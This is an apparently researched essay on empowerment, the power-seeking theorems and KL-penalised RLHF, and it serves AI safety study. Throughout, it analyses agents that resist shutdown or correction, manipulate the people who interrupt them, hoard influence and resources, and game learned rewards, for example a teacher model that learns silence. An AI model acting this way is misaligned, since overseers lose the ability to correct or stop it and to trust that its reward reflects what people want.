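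Suppose an agent can visit four rooms. If it starts by visiting them equally often, the largest change it could need is 2 bits, to switch entirely to one room. If it starts with 70% of its visits in one room and 10% in each of the others, the largest change is 3.32 bits. In general, the starting point that minimises the largest change is the average behaviour of the skills that maximise mutual information. The proof treats adaptation as a single exact update and leaves out data collection. Eysenbach and colleagues also show that the skills may not include the best policy for every reward, however many skills the agent learns.

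Ji and colleagues consider random rewards instead of an adversary. They prove that in a finite world where each state's reward varies independently around zero, an agent that chooses its best existing skill earns an average of at least about half the mutual information of its skills, measured in nats. For the four rooms, ignoring travel time, the guaranteed average is 0.69 and the actual average is about 2.06.

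More empowerment doesn't always prepare an agent better. In one example, an agent that can reliably reach two destinations has more empowerment than an agent with three destinations it often misses, yet the second agent adapts better to a random reward. The guarantee also fails if rewards vary much more over some states than others. An agent could then have great control over things that never affect its reward and almost none over the things that do. Human preferences are uneven in this way, since most people care far more about the state of a dam than about the position of a dial.

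An evolutionary account explains why a bonus can be useful without being the designer's goal. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) asks which reward function an agent should have if something else, such as reproductive success, determines how well it has done. A search trains agents on many reward functions and keeps the one whose agents do best by that measure. Even in simple problems, many of these reward functions worked better than the obvious task reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues) extends the idea to rewards that lead to success across a range of environments.

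Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, accordingly see intrinsic and extrinsic reward as a continuum. This conflicts with Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion, which separates the two by whether the reward depends on the meaning of information. For safety, the evolutionary account is both reassuring and worrying. A curiosity bonus may be only a means to better task performance, but an agent that comes to value the bonus itself has no built-in reason to stop pursuing it when it no longer helps with the task, just as a taste for sugar outlasts the scarcity that made it useful.

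### After the bonus is gone

The results on optimal policies describe agents that have learned perfectly, but a real agent may keep habits from earlier in training. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, one of the methods that Forbes and colleagues compared in Montezuma's Revenge, steadily reduces the weight on the bonus to zero before training ends. Ideally, this leaves the agent enough time to unlearn anything the bonus taught it that interferes with the task.

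Further training on task reward can correct only behaviour that reduces task reward in situations the agent still meets. Suppose a curiosity bonus has taught a robot to open every door. If each door delays a task reward by one step and the discount factor is 0.99, opening a door reduces the discounted value of that reward by 1%, so training discourages the habit only weakly. If opening doors does not reduce task reward, training does not consistently discourage it. Once training has ended, removing the bonus does not change how a fixed policy behaves, because the policy chooses actions from its inputs and no longer learns from rewards.

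The game experiments provide only indirect evidence, because the curious agents kept training on a curiosity reward. The RND agents' loss of interest in keys and doors suggests that a behaviour can disappear when its reward does, but newer rewards could have displaced the habit. Forbes and colleagues' comparison did remove a bonus during training, but a game score doesn't show whether the agent still seeks novelty when that interferes with the task.

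A direct test would compare agents that reached the same task score through different training. One group would train on task reward alone, another with an added potential-based bonus, and a third with a bonus at every step that fades to zero partway through training. The experimenter would then stop all learning and put the agents in unfamiliar places where any detour towards something new, or towards more control, reduces task reward. If the third group took more of these detours than the first, the bonus would have created a drive that outlasted it. If the third group took them only in places that resembled its training environment, a narrower habit would be a more likely explanation. The same comparison could work for language models, whose reinforcement learning sometimes includes an entropy bonus.

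## How does wanting influence for its own sake differ from needing it for a goal?

An agent can seek influence without receiving a bonus for it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It can't deliver the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on staying on. Money, computing power and freedom of movement are useful for many goals in the same way. Writers on AI safety call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same means.

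*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) credits the hypothesis to Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper and to later books by Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It cites Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that turns the planet, including its people, into computing equipment in order to prove a famous mathematical conjecture. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker have replied that these fears project human instincts onto machines. Turner and colleagues therefore asked whether the structure of the environment alone could produce a tendency to seek power.

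### Power as the ability to reach goals

Their measure, POWER, is the average success an agent could have from a given state if its reward function were drawn at random:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward that an agent starting in state $s$ could collect under $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect where it is now. The fraction in front rescales the result so that a constant reward of 1 per step gives a value of 1.

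The small world with the off state, the corridor and the hall has eleven places where an agent can stay forever. Suppose each place has an independent reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The best of $k$ such rewards averages $k/(k+1)$, which gives the POWER of each state.

| State | Resting places within reach | One-step empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off state | 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Corridor | 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
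| Hall | 8 | 3 bits | 0.89 |
| Hall with eight more exits | 16 | 4 bits | 0.94 |

Empowerment and POWER rank the states in the same order, but POWER levels off as the number of options grows. Doubling the options always adds one bit of empowerment, while the best of sixteen rewards is only slightly better than the best of eight.

Empowerment and POWER can also disagree about which state is better. Suppose an agent passes through one of two rooms and then enters one of two others. In one building its first choice fixes the second, and in another it makes the two choices separately. Empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings, whether the horizon is one step or two, because it depends only on where the agent can be at the end of the horizon. With independent random rewards in all four rooms, the agent can collect 1.33 on average if it makes the choices separately and 1.23 if the first fixes the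 second. Turner and colleagues use a similar example to argue that POWER is the better measure of control, though they accept that a version of empowerment defined over whole paths might also handle it.

POWER depends on which reward functions are likely. If the agent is certain to have a reward function that gives reward only in the off state, the off state has the highest POWER. Any claim that agents tend to seek power therefore needs a way of counting reward functions.

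### Why most reward functions favour the hall

Turner and colleagues count the ways of rearranging a reward function's values among the states. Some arrangements put the agent's best resting place on the corridor side. In any of these, swapping the corridor's reward with the hall's, and the reward of the corridor's exit with that of one of the hall's exits, moves the best resting place to the hall side. Every arrangement that favours the corridor therefore has its own partner that favours the hall, so at least as many arrangements favour the hall.

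The theorem generalises this argument. For an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, one set of final outcomes is optimal at least as often as a second set if it contains a copy of the second with the states relabelled, and if neither set shares states with the remaining outcomes. The proof assumes a finite world, a reward for each state and an agent that acts optimally. A related result holds at every discount factor, but it requires the paths to match as well as the final outcomes. Many environments have such symmetries, for example because they contain several similar rooms.

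In the small world, the highest reward is equally likely to be at any of the eleven resting places, so it is on the hall side with probability 8/11, on the corridor side with probability 2/11 and in the off state with probability 1/11. An empowerment maximiser always enters the hall. The reward maximiser's choice also depends on its discount factor. When the discount factor is near zero, only the next state's reward affects the choice, so the reward maximiser enters the hall one time in three.

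Turner and colleagues apply the same counting to Pac-Man, where being caught leads to a single final screen and staying alive leads to thousands of others. Under most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's score, a patient agent does best to avoid the ghosts. This is a limited result about shutdown, because in the small world the off state is best one time in eleven, as often as each exit. Shutdown is unlikely to be best because it is one outcome among many, whereas for an empowerment maximiser it always ties for the worst possible outcome.

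### What would satisfy each agent

The reward maximiser enters the hall as a means to its goal. In seven cases out of eight, it immediately leaves through the exit that maximises its reward and can never return. Overall, nine out of eleven reward maximisers end in a state with zero empowerment, either one of the eight exits or the off state. They needed options only to reach their goal, whereas the agent that maximises potential empowerment stays in the hall forever.

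Adding a door from the start state straight to the reward maximiser's preferred exit would expose this difference. If the reward maximiser discounts later rewards at all, it takes the new door and skips the hall. The empowerment maximiser still enters the hall, because the shortcut leads to a state with no options. This suggests testing real agents by giving them what they appear to be working towards and seeing whether they keep acquiring control.

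Turner and colleagues describe a case where a reward maximiser passes up some options, even though it needs options to reach its goal. One junction leads to three resting places, and another leads to two of the same three by a shorter route. With random rewards, the first junction has a POWER of 0.75 and the second 0.67, yet the second is the better choice two times in three. An agent that valued options for their own sake would always choose the first junction if it looked far enough ahead to count all three places.

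Changing the goal also works differently for the two kinds of agent. For a reward maximiser with random rewards in the other states, a reward of 0.9 in the off state makes shutdown the best outcome 35% of the time, and a reward of 1 makes it best every time. A pure empowerment maximiser has no reward to adjust, so a designer would have to add a second term to its objective that gives more than 3 points per step in the off state, to outweigh the hall's 3 bits.

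Instrumental power-seeking can still be severe. An agent that needs influence for an open-ended goal may never have enough. Minsky's machine could always use another computer to check its proof, whereas a robot that wants to deliver one cup of coffee has no further need to stay on once it has delivered it. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Limiting the goal could stop an agent that needs influence only to achieve it, but an agent that values influence itself would keep seeking it after reaching every other goal it had.

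### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real agents seldom act optimally. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to "retargetable" decision procedures, which choose different outcomes when someone changes a setting such as the reward. Turner argues that useful training methods are often retargetable because they are meant to produce whatever behaviour the designer rewards. The thesis also shows that a larger share of settings leads to power-seeking when more power is at stake.

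But training doesn't pick goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for this by considering only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. Their example is CoinRun, a game whose training levels always had a coin at the far end. In those levels, an agent that wanted the coin would have behaved the same as one that wanted to reach the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

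Now suppose the agent faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and it has seen none of the states that could follow. Rearranging a goal's rewards for those unseen states doesn't change how the agent would have behaved in training, so the goal stays compatible with training. Suppose also that by carrying on, the agent could reach any of $n$ states to which it can keep returning. If a compatible goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of those states produces a compatible goal that favours carrying on. For each compatible goal that favours shutdown there are therefore at least $n$ that don't, so an agent with a randomly chosen compatible goal avoids shutdown with probability at least $n/(n+1)$.

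If the whole small world were new to the agent, $n$ would be 10 and the probability would be at least 10/11. The discount factor would have to be above 0.5, because the proof requires the agent to value repeated visits to each state more than a single visit to the shutdown state.

Krakovna and Kramar prove this result mathematically and report no experiment. Their stated simplifying assumptions include a finite world, rewards that are never negative, and no way back from the new situation to any state seen in training. The assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely matters most. Neural networks usually treat new situations like similar ones they have seen. An agent that learned to stop when someone pressed a red button would probably also stop for an orange one, but the proof allows the value of stopping to be reassigned to any other unseen state. The result shows that good behaviour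 in training doesn't logically rule out resistance to shutdown, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how often resistance will occur.

### Objections to counting goals

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case against drawing conclusions about catastrophe from these theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He begins by distinguishing finding something useful from pursuing it. He would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many intelligent agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The theorem shows only that optimal agents tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

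He also cites Dmitri Gallow, who found that only a few common aims follow if we assume little about an agent's desires. Agents would tend to preserve their options, keep their current goals and leave less of the future to chance. Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer others to interact with.

This objection refutes the strong conclusion. Turner and colleagues themselves write that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. But the objection does not refute the weaker conclusion, and an agent that resists correction could do serious harm without disempowering everyone.

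Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether rearranging reward functions reveals anything about real agents. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values produces a robber, but that doesn't mean the person narrowly avoided becoming one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, three quarters of the possible arrangements favour a crime instead of half, yet the person is no more likely to commit one. That likelihood depends on how people acquire their values, which the theorem doesn't model.

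Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this point. They note that some arrangements are more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar come closer to an answer by including training in their proof, but they still assume that rewards for unseen states could equally well have been arranged in any other way, an assumption Thorstad rejects.

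In another objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless rooms that the agent can enter but never leave. If the small world's off state became a Dreamland of 20 rooms, there would be 30 resting places. A reward maximiser with random rewards would enter Dreamland two times in three and the hall only 27% of the time. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem must either accept that adding Dreamland removes the danger or say that a clever agent would see that all the rooms are much alike, in which case they can no longer infer much from shutdown being a single state.

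Dreamland works differently on an agent that values influence for its own sake. A network of 20 distinguishable rooms offers 4.32 bits of one-step empowerment, while the hall offers 3, so the agent goes in and stays, even if the rooms are alike in every way that matters. Dreamland might therefore be more reliable against an intrinsic drive than against an instrumental one. It would also be hard to scale, since matching an outside world that offered 20 bits would take more than a million rooms.

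Thorstad also complains that these arguments treat machines as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to grasp why they shouldn't. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Turner had already argued in his thesis that a machine might know what people want without aiming to do it. Thorstad accepts this distinction but says that those who expect machines to lack moral motivation have to argue for it. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence of understanding, but what a model says it would do is weak evidence of what it would choose.

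Objections to counting goals matter little for an agent that really does maximise empowerment, because its preference for the hall over the off state doesn't depend on which of many possible reward functions it has. But Thorstad's question about degree still applies, because an agent that wants influence for its own sake may also have other values that restrain it. Someone also has to show that training would produce this desire for influence.

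### Does universal AI want influence for itself?

Hayashi and Takahashi claim to find such an appetite in AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises reward across all computable environments. They contrast their explanation with Turner and colleagues' instrumental one. In their illustration, an agent chooses between two regions with the same short-term reward, one where it has a lot of control and one where it has little. They say an agent interested only in external reward might be indifferent, while an agent that seeks empowerment would choose the region with more control. This contrast is fair for a short-sighted agent, but a patient reward maximiser may also choose the region with more control because it expects to find reward there later.

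Their proof concerns Self-AIXI, a version that learns by predicting its own actions. It has a mixed policy $\zeta$, which moves towards the optimal policy $\pi^*$ as it learns. Over $k$ steps, their central equation amounts to

$$\text{variational empowerment} = \text{empowerment} - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\mathrm{KL}[\pi_i^* \,\|\, \zeta_i]$$

As the agent learns, the KL divergence between the two policies falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi take this to mean that the agent has maximised variational empowerment, and conclude that AIXI is an empowerment maximiser.

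The small world shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose the task reward is highest at the corridor's exit, so the optimal policy is to enter the corridor and then leave through the exit. At the start, the agent's two-step empowerment is 3.46 bits whatever policy it follows. If the learning agent gives each of the two correct actions a probability of one half, the KL term is 2 bits and the variational estimate is 1.46 bits. Once it has learned the optimal policy, the KL term is zero and the estimate rises to 3.46 bits, but the agent's real influence at the start hasn't changed. The agent then goes to the corridor's exit, where its empowerment is zero.

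Replacing empowerment with the information the policy actually transmits doesn't fix the argument. The optimal policy in this example always takes the same two actions, so it transmits no information.

An earlier step is also doubtful, because Hayashi and Takahashi replace the decoder, which infers an action from its outcome, with the agent's policy, which chooses the action before the outcome occurs. In the example with four buttons and two lamps, seeing which lamp was lit raised the probability of each button wired to it from one quarter to one half. If the decoder's probabilities for a single action equal the policy's, as their equations require, the outcome carries no information about the action, so the mutual information is zero.

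The KL term isn't essential to the agent either. Hayashi and Takahashi say that setting its weight to zero gives the original Self-AIXI, which earlier work had shown to converge to AIXI's performance under suitable conditions. AIXI may well seek power in many environments, but it would do so for the reward it expects. The proof gives no reason to think that AIXI would keep that power if giving it up brought more reward.

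### When a means becomes an end

An agent could still come to value influence for its own sake if its training rewarded influence as a step towards something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how this can happen when a system learns its reward function from people's choices.

A common way to train a reward model is to have people compare two short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer. The model learns to assign each state a reward that explains those preferences, on the assumption that people judged only the rewards within the clips. But people also look ahead, so someone may prefer a clip in which a robot picks up a key because a key opens doors. The reward model may then learn to reward holding a key for its own sake.

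Marklund and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. Suppose people only compare pairs of single moves from the same state, and judge each move by its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. If the comparisons link all the states and the data is unlimited, the learned reward for each state equals its long-term value plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

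Suppose people want a single delivery through one of the hall's exits, worth 10 points on arrival and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, being in the hall is worth 9 points, because the delivery is one step away. If a reward model incorrectly outputs this value as the reward, the agent receives 9 points for every step it spends in the hall. Waiting there forever is then worth 90 points, while making the delivery is worth 18, including the 9 points for the first step in the hall. The agent therefore stays in the hall and keeps its options open, as the empowerment maximiser did, although nobody meant to reward options. Using the value of each state as a potential instead, as Ng and colleagues proposed, would have left the best policy unchanged.

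A small error in the reward model can make an agent seek a stepping stone for its own sake. In Marklund and colleagues' main example, an agent moves from an ordinary state to a stepping stone, then to a goal, and then back to the ordinary state. The reward is 0 in the ordinary state, −1 at the stepping stone and, say, 100 at the goal. If each attempt to leave the ordinary state has a 1% chance of success, the best policy earns an average of 0.97 per step. Now suppose the reward model gives the stepping stone a reward of 1 instead of −1. The agent then maximizes the learned reward by staying on the stepping stone forever, where the true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

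The error is so damaging because the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can stay at the stepping stone for as long as it likes. Influence often allows the same kind of staying, since an agent can usually hold money, access or keys for much longer than it takes to use them. The theorem about small errors covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that mistakes in practice won't be neat blends of reward and value.

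They do describe a real case, from earlier work by Ibarz and colleagues on learning rewards from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent had to cross a ladder to get a key. The learned reward function rewarded it for being close to the key, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which Thorstad cites, an agent learned to open chests with keys. When the experimenters put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The reward function in that experiment was correct, but the agent had still learned during training to treat the means as a goal. Thorstad replies that these are very simple systems and that any current language model could explain why hoarding keys is a mistake.

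These experiments did not reward influence in general, and a liking for keys or ladders is a narrow habit. To develop a broad drive for influence, an agent would have to be rewarded for many different means and learn what they have in common. Turner imagines this happening to a future system trained on a wide range of tasks, nearly all of which were easier if it stayed alive and gained resources. He says the scenario is too specific to be likely to happen exactly as described.

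Confusing means with ends can make an agent resist shutdown even when people want it to shut down. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent whose designers want it to switch itself off. Steps towards switching off help achieve this, so a flawed reward model rewards them. The agent can then collect more reward by repeatedly preparing to switch off and never doing so.

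## What does the divergence view imply for safety?

The arguments about power in the previous section mostly concern agents that maximise a reward. An agent that matches a target distribution tries to keep its inputs close to that distribution, which could make it hard to correct. But it also has a reason not to push any one outcome to an extreme, which could make it safer than a maximiser.

### Niches and human correction

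Hafner and colleagues expect an agent whose target is a world model to settle into a "niche", a range of situations where it can predict its inputs and remain "despite external perturbations". The idea comes partly from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. A thermostat does roughly this when it keeps a room at 20 degrees after someone opens a window. A more flexible world model can predict more kinds of input, so the agent's niche is larger. Hafner and colleagues suggest that agents with powerful enough models would not need task rewards.

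They do not discuss whether human correction would count as a perturbation, but it's reasonable to infer that it could. Suppose the target gives a 5% probability to runs in which people interrupt the agent, and people actually interrupt it in 20% of runs. The divergence is then 0.14 nats, and the agent could bring it to zero by preventing three out of four interruptions. If people never interrupted, the divergence would be 0.05 nats, and the agent would have a slight reason to provoke interruptions. The agent's incentive depends on how the actual rate of interruption compares with the target rate, whether or not people have good reasons to interrupt.

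The agent's incentive to avoid or seek shutdown depends on whether the divergence includes inputs after shutdown. If those inputs count as blank, and the target gives a blank input a 1% probability at each step, each step after shutdown adds 4.6 nats to the divergence. If counting stops at shutdown, the agent may instead have a reason to switch itself off at once, because when the target's probabilities sum to one, each further input either increases the total divergence or leaves it unchanged.

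An agent with a large niche may be no harder to live with than one with a small niche. An agent that favours 1,000 situations equally would turn up in more places than one that favours two, so it might get in people's way more often. But it has less reason to resist losing any particular situation, because closing off one of the 1,000 raises its divergence by only 0.001 nats, while closing off one of two raises it by 0.69.

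The agent may also be able to change its model instead of resisting. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a 2024 interview by Daniel Filan, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit says that an active inference agent would by default explore a little and then make its environment more predictable, because the basic theory gives it no other preference. In his account, preferences come from "fixed priors", beliefs that experience can't revise. A person who can't stop believing that their body will stay at 37 degrees has to put on a coat when they get cold.

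The divergence view suggests that an agent that can revise all its beliefs might learn to expect correction, after which correction would no longer create a mismatch between its beliefs and what happens. An agent with a fixed belief that it will still be running tomorrow could only reduce the mismatch by staying on. A designer could instead try to fix the belief that the agent stops whenever someone tells it to. That belief would have to be about how the agent responds to the instruction, not how often the instruction comes. Otherwise, the agent would have a reason to control the people giving it.

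Nobody has tested these predictions on an agent with a rich world model and people who correct it. The nearest evidence comes from the surprise-minimising agents that froze moving particles and shot monsters to keep their worlds orderly. Hafner and colleagues note that matching the target reduces to surprise minimisation when the agent's actions don't affect the input entropy, so those experiments are directly relevant to that case.

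### How entropy competes with reward

An agent that matches its target distribution pursues other outcomes as well as the best one. Hafner and colleagues describe the entropy term as a way to stop optimisation before it reaches a single solution and to allow for possible errors in the agent's model. This would be useful if the designer had misspecified the reward, but the term also weakens the effect of a correct reward.

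Suppose there is one outcome people want and 1,000 neutral ones, and the agent can reach any of them freely. Measured in nats, each extra unit of reward multiplies an outcome's weight in the target by $e$, or about 2.7. An advantage of 5 nats makes the wanted outcome 148 times as likely as any single neutral one, but the neutral ones still outweigh it together. Its share is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 1000} \approx 0.13$$

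| Neutral outcomes | Wanted outcome's share with a 5-nat advantage | Advantage needed for a 90% share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 4.5 nats |
| 1,000 | 13% | 9.1 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 16.0 nats |

A reward maximiser would always choose the favoured outcome, however small its advantage. If the 1,000 other outcomes were harmful instead of neutral, the matching agent would cause harm in 87% of its runs, even though each harmful outcome had a reward 5 nats lower than the favoured one. But if the reward favoured that outcome by mistake, the matching agent would produce it in only 13% of its runs. The difference between the two agents shrinks as the rewards get larger, and with an advantage of 12 nats the matching agent would produce the favoured outcome more than 99% of the time.

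A matching agent also brings about unlikely outcomes on purpose. If its target gives an accident a 5% probability, the agent aims to cause that accident in one of every twenty runs, and over a hundred runs at least one accident is almost certain. This is a particular problem when the target is an accurate model of the world, because accidents happen and such a model has to give them some probability. To rule an outcome out completely, the designer has to give it zero probability, which requires thinking of it in advance.

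KL divergence does at least penalize the agent only slightly for leaving out an outcome. Never causing the accident gives a divergence of only 0.05 nats, whereas always producing an outcome with a target probability of one in a million gives 13.8 nats. A small additional penalty on accidents would therefore be enough to make them rare.

### Language models as a working case

Companies have used a target of this kind to train language models. A model first learns to predict a large body of text, most of it written by people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains it to score higher on a reward model learned from people's comparisons of replies. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this step typically includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, because a language model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit errors in that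 reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that this amounts to divergence minimisation. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ the reference model, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_0]$$

where $x$ is a whole piece of text, $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model is

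$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

This is the target of KL-regularised control, with the reference model in place of the passive dynamics. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the exact relation, $\beta \ln Z - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*]$, so raising the penalised reward is the same as reducing the divergence from the target.

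In the following example, the reference model gives three kinds of reply, and the last three columns show the target for different penalties.

| Reply | Reference model | Reward | $\beta = 4$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 20% | 2 | 31% | 68% | 94% |
| Evasive | 70% | 0 | 66% | 32% | 6% |
| Insulting | 10% | −4 | 3% | 0.08% | 0.0003% |

People's preferences enter this target through the comparisons that trained the reward model. Human text enters through the reference model, but it records what people write, including insults, rather than what they would like an assistant to write. The reward only multiplies these probabilities, so insults never reach zero probability. Korbak and colleagues mention an alternative for rules with no exceptions, which is to give forbidden text zero probability and leave the relative probabilities of all other text unchanged.

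They also separate two ways this kind of training can fail. The designer may specify the wrong target, or training may not get the model close enough to the right one. More training can help in the second case, but in the first it would only bring the model closer to the wrong target. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. In two studies they cite, annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time, and the annotators often come from only one or two parts of the world.

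Korbak and colleagues conclude that matching a distribution, rather than maximising reward, explains why this training works. Without the penalty, maximising reward eventually leaves the model repeating its highest-scoring text, or a few texts that tie for that score. But some methods that minimise a divergence without being equivalent to reinforcement learning work about as well as training with the penalty.

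Later work shows that the penalty doesn't guarantee variety. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that the target is often very narrow, so a model that loses variety may be optimizing the objective correctly. If two correct answers earn the same reward and the reference model gives one nine times as often as the other, so does the target, however strong the penalty. If one answer scores 0.1 more than another and $\beta$ is 0.01, the target multiplies their ratio under the reference model by about 22,000. GX-Chen and colleagues rescale the rewards so that the target covers all the high-scoring answers, and report better variety and performance in models of language and chemical structures.

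*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising expected reward, and argues that the penalty only counteracts this and needs careful tuning. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a lower bound on the best strategy's probability under the target distribution. If the reference model uses that strategy one time in 1,001, and its reward is 1 higher than any other strategy's, then with a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$ its target probability is at least about 96%. The entropy term can therefore be too weak to stop the model from concentrating on whatever the reward favours.

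### When the reward or the reference model is wrong

Even a strong penalty on divergence may not protect against a faulty reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. If it wrongly gives 1,000 points to one reply in a million, a language model that produces such replies 1% of the time gains 10 points on average, with a divergence of only 0.08 nats. If it instead gives a million points to one reply in a trillion, producing those replies once in 100,000 gains the same 10 points with a divergence of 0.00015 nats. Where errors follow this pattern, the language model can reach any level of reward with almost no divergence, while being no more useful than the reference model.

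Kwa and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty does lead to good results if large reward errors are rare enough and unrelated to how good a reply is. They tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. One test was ambiguous, but overall, very high scores seemed rare enough to fit the safer case. They add that errors in practice probably are related to quality, and that later reward models could give very high scores more often. Limiting the reward to a fixed range also prevents the extreme case.

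The problem can also lie in the reference model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers an ideal predictor that has learned to imitate trusted people. When something unprecedented happens, the predictor is uncertain what those people would do next, so it has to give some probability to simple behaviour that they would never choose. An agent that pursues reward can exploit this by waiting for an unprecedented event and then switching to a simple, high-scoring policy, which incurs the divergence penalty only once. An action to which the predictor gives a probability of one in 22,000 adds 10 nats to the divergence.

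Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on this divergence from the imitation that depends on how simply a program can describe the event and the goal. More training data raises the limit extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. The agent can therefore stay close to the imitation while doing something that the people it imitates would never do.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained a language model to play a teacher, with another copy of the model as the student, and rewarded the teacher when the student's replies had a positive tone. They used Mixtral, an open language model, as the reference and limited the teacher's divergence from it over each conversation of 256 tokens (pieces of words). An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, so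 the student said nothing either and the teacher kept receiving reward. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few replies. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher moved towards silence but couldn't always stay silent.

GPT-3.5 chose the untrained model's conversations over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't reduce the share of silent replies, and with a 20-nat budget they increased it. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token. They also note that their theorem concerns an idealised predictor and that their trained models were too weak to confirm it fully. A silent teacher is harmless, but the result shows that a simple change of behaviour may need very little divergence.

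One proposal is a more cautious imitator. For each action, it uses the lowest probability given by any still-plausible model of the trusted person, and it asks for help with whatever probability is left over. An agent that stays close to this imitator would, with high probability, stay close to the trusted person. But no one knows how to build a practical version, and the agent would sometimes stop to ask for help instead of acting.

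Other findings also suggest that the penalty is a weak safeguard. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites work by Gao and colleagues in which explicit penalties increased the learned reward a model gained for the same divergence, but not the reward its designers wanted. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that such penalties could not keep training both stable and improving. They discourage text that is unlikely under the reference model, but not the loss of good text the trained model used to produce. By the definition of KL divergence, dropping a tenth of the reference model's repertoire increases the divergence by only 0.11 nats. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate, and reports better results than with a KL penalty across a range of tasks.

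### Language models and fixed beliefs

Kulveit describes training a language model on text as an extreme case of active inference, in which the system perceives but doesn't act. He thinks this state is unstable, because people publish or act on what a model writes and later models learn from the results. As this feedback loop tightens, he expects models to become more like agents that change the world to match their predictions. In active inference, people keep warm by acting to fulfil a fixed belief that their bodies are warm. Text prediction alone gives a model nothing like this belief, but developers try to add similar ones in later training, such as beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say.

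Filan objected that such beliefs can't be very deep if people can remove a large model's safety training for less than $100. Kulveit agreed that they are much shallower than a person's, because people build their whole picture of the world around needs they have had since birth, while a language model forms its picture first and is patched afterwards. If he is right, a model's preferences may be easier to change than a person's, but that would also make the preferences that protect people easier to remove. Kulveit offered much of this as speculation, and he called active inference an unfinished theory whose claims may go too far.

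### Can the framework predict anything?

Because a target can be defined to copy an agent's behaviour, the framework fits an agent that obeys a stop command as easily as one that disables the stop button. On this objection, the framework can be used to explain either agent afterwards, but it can't be used to predict which one a designer will get.

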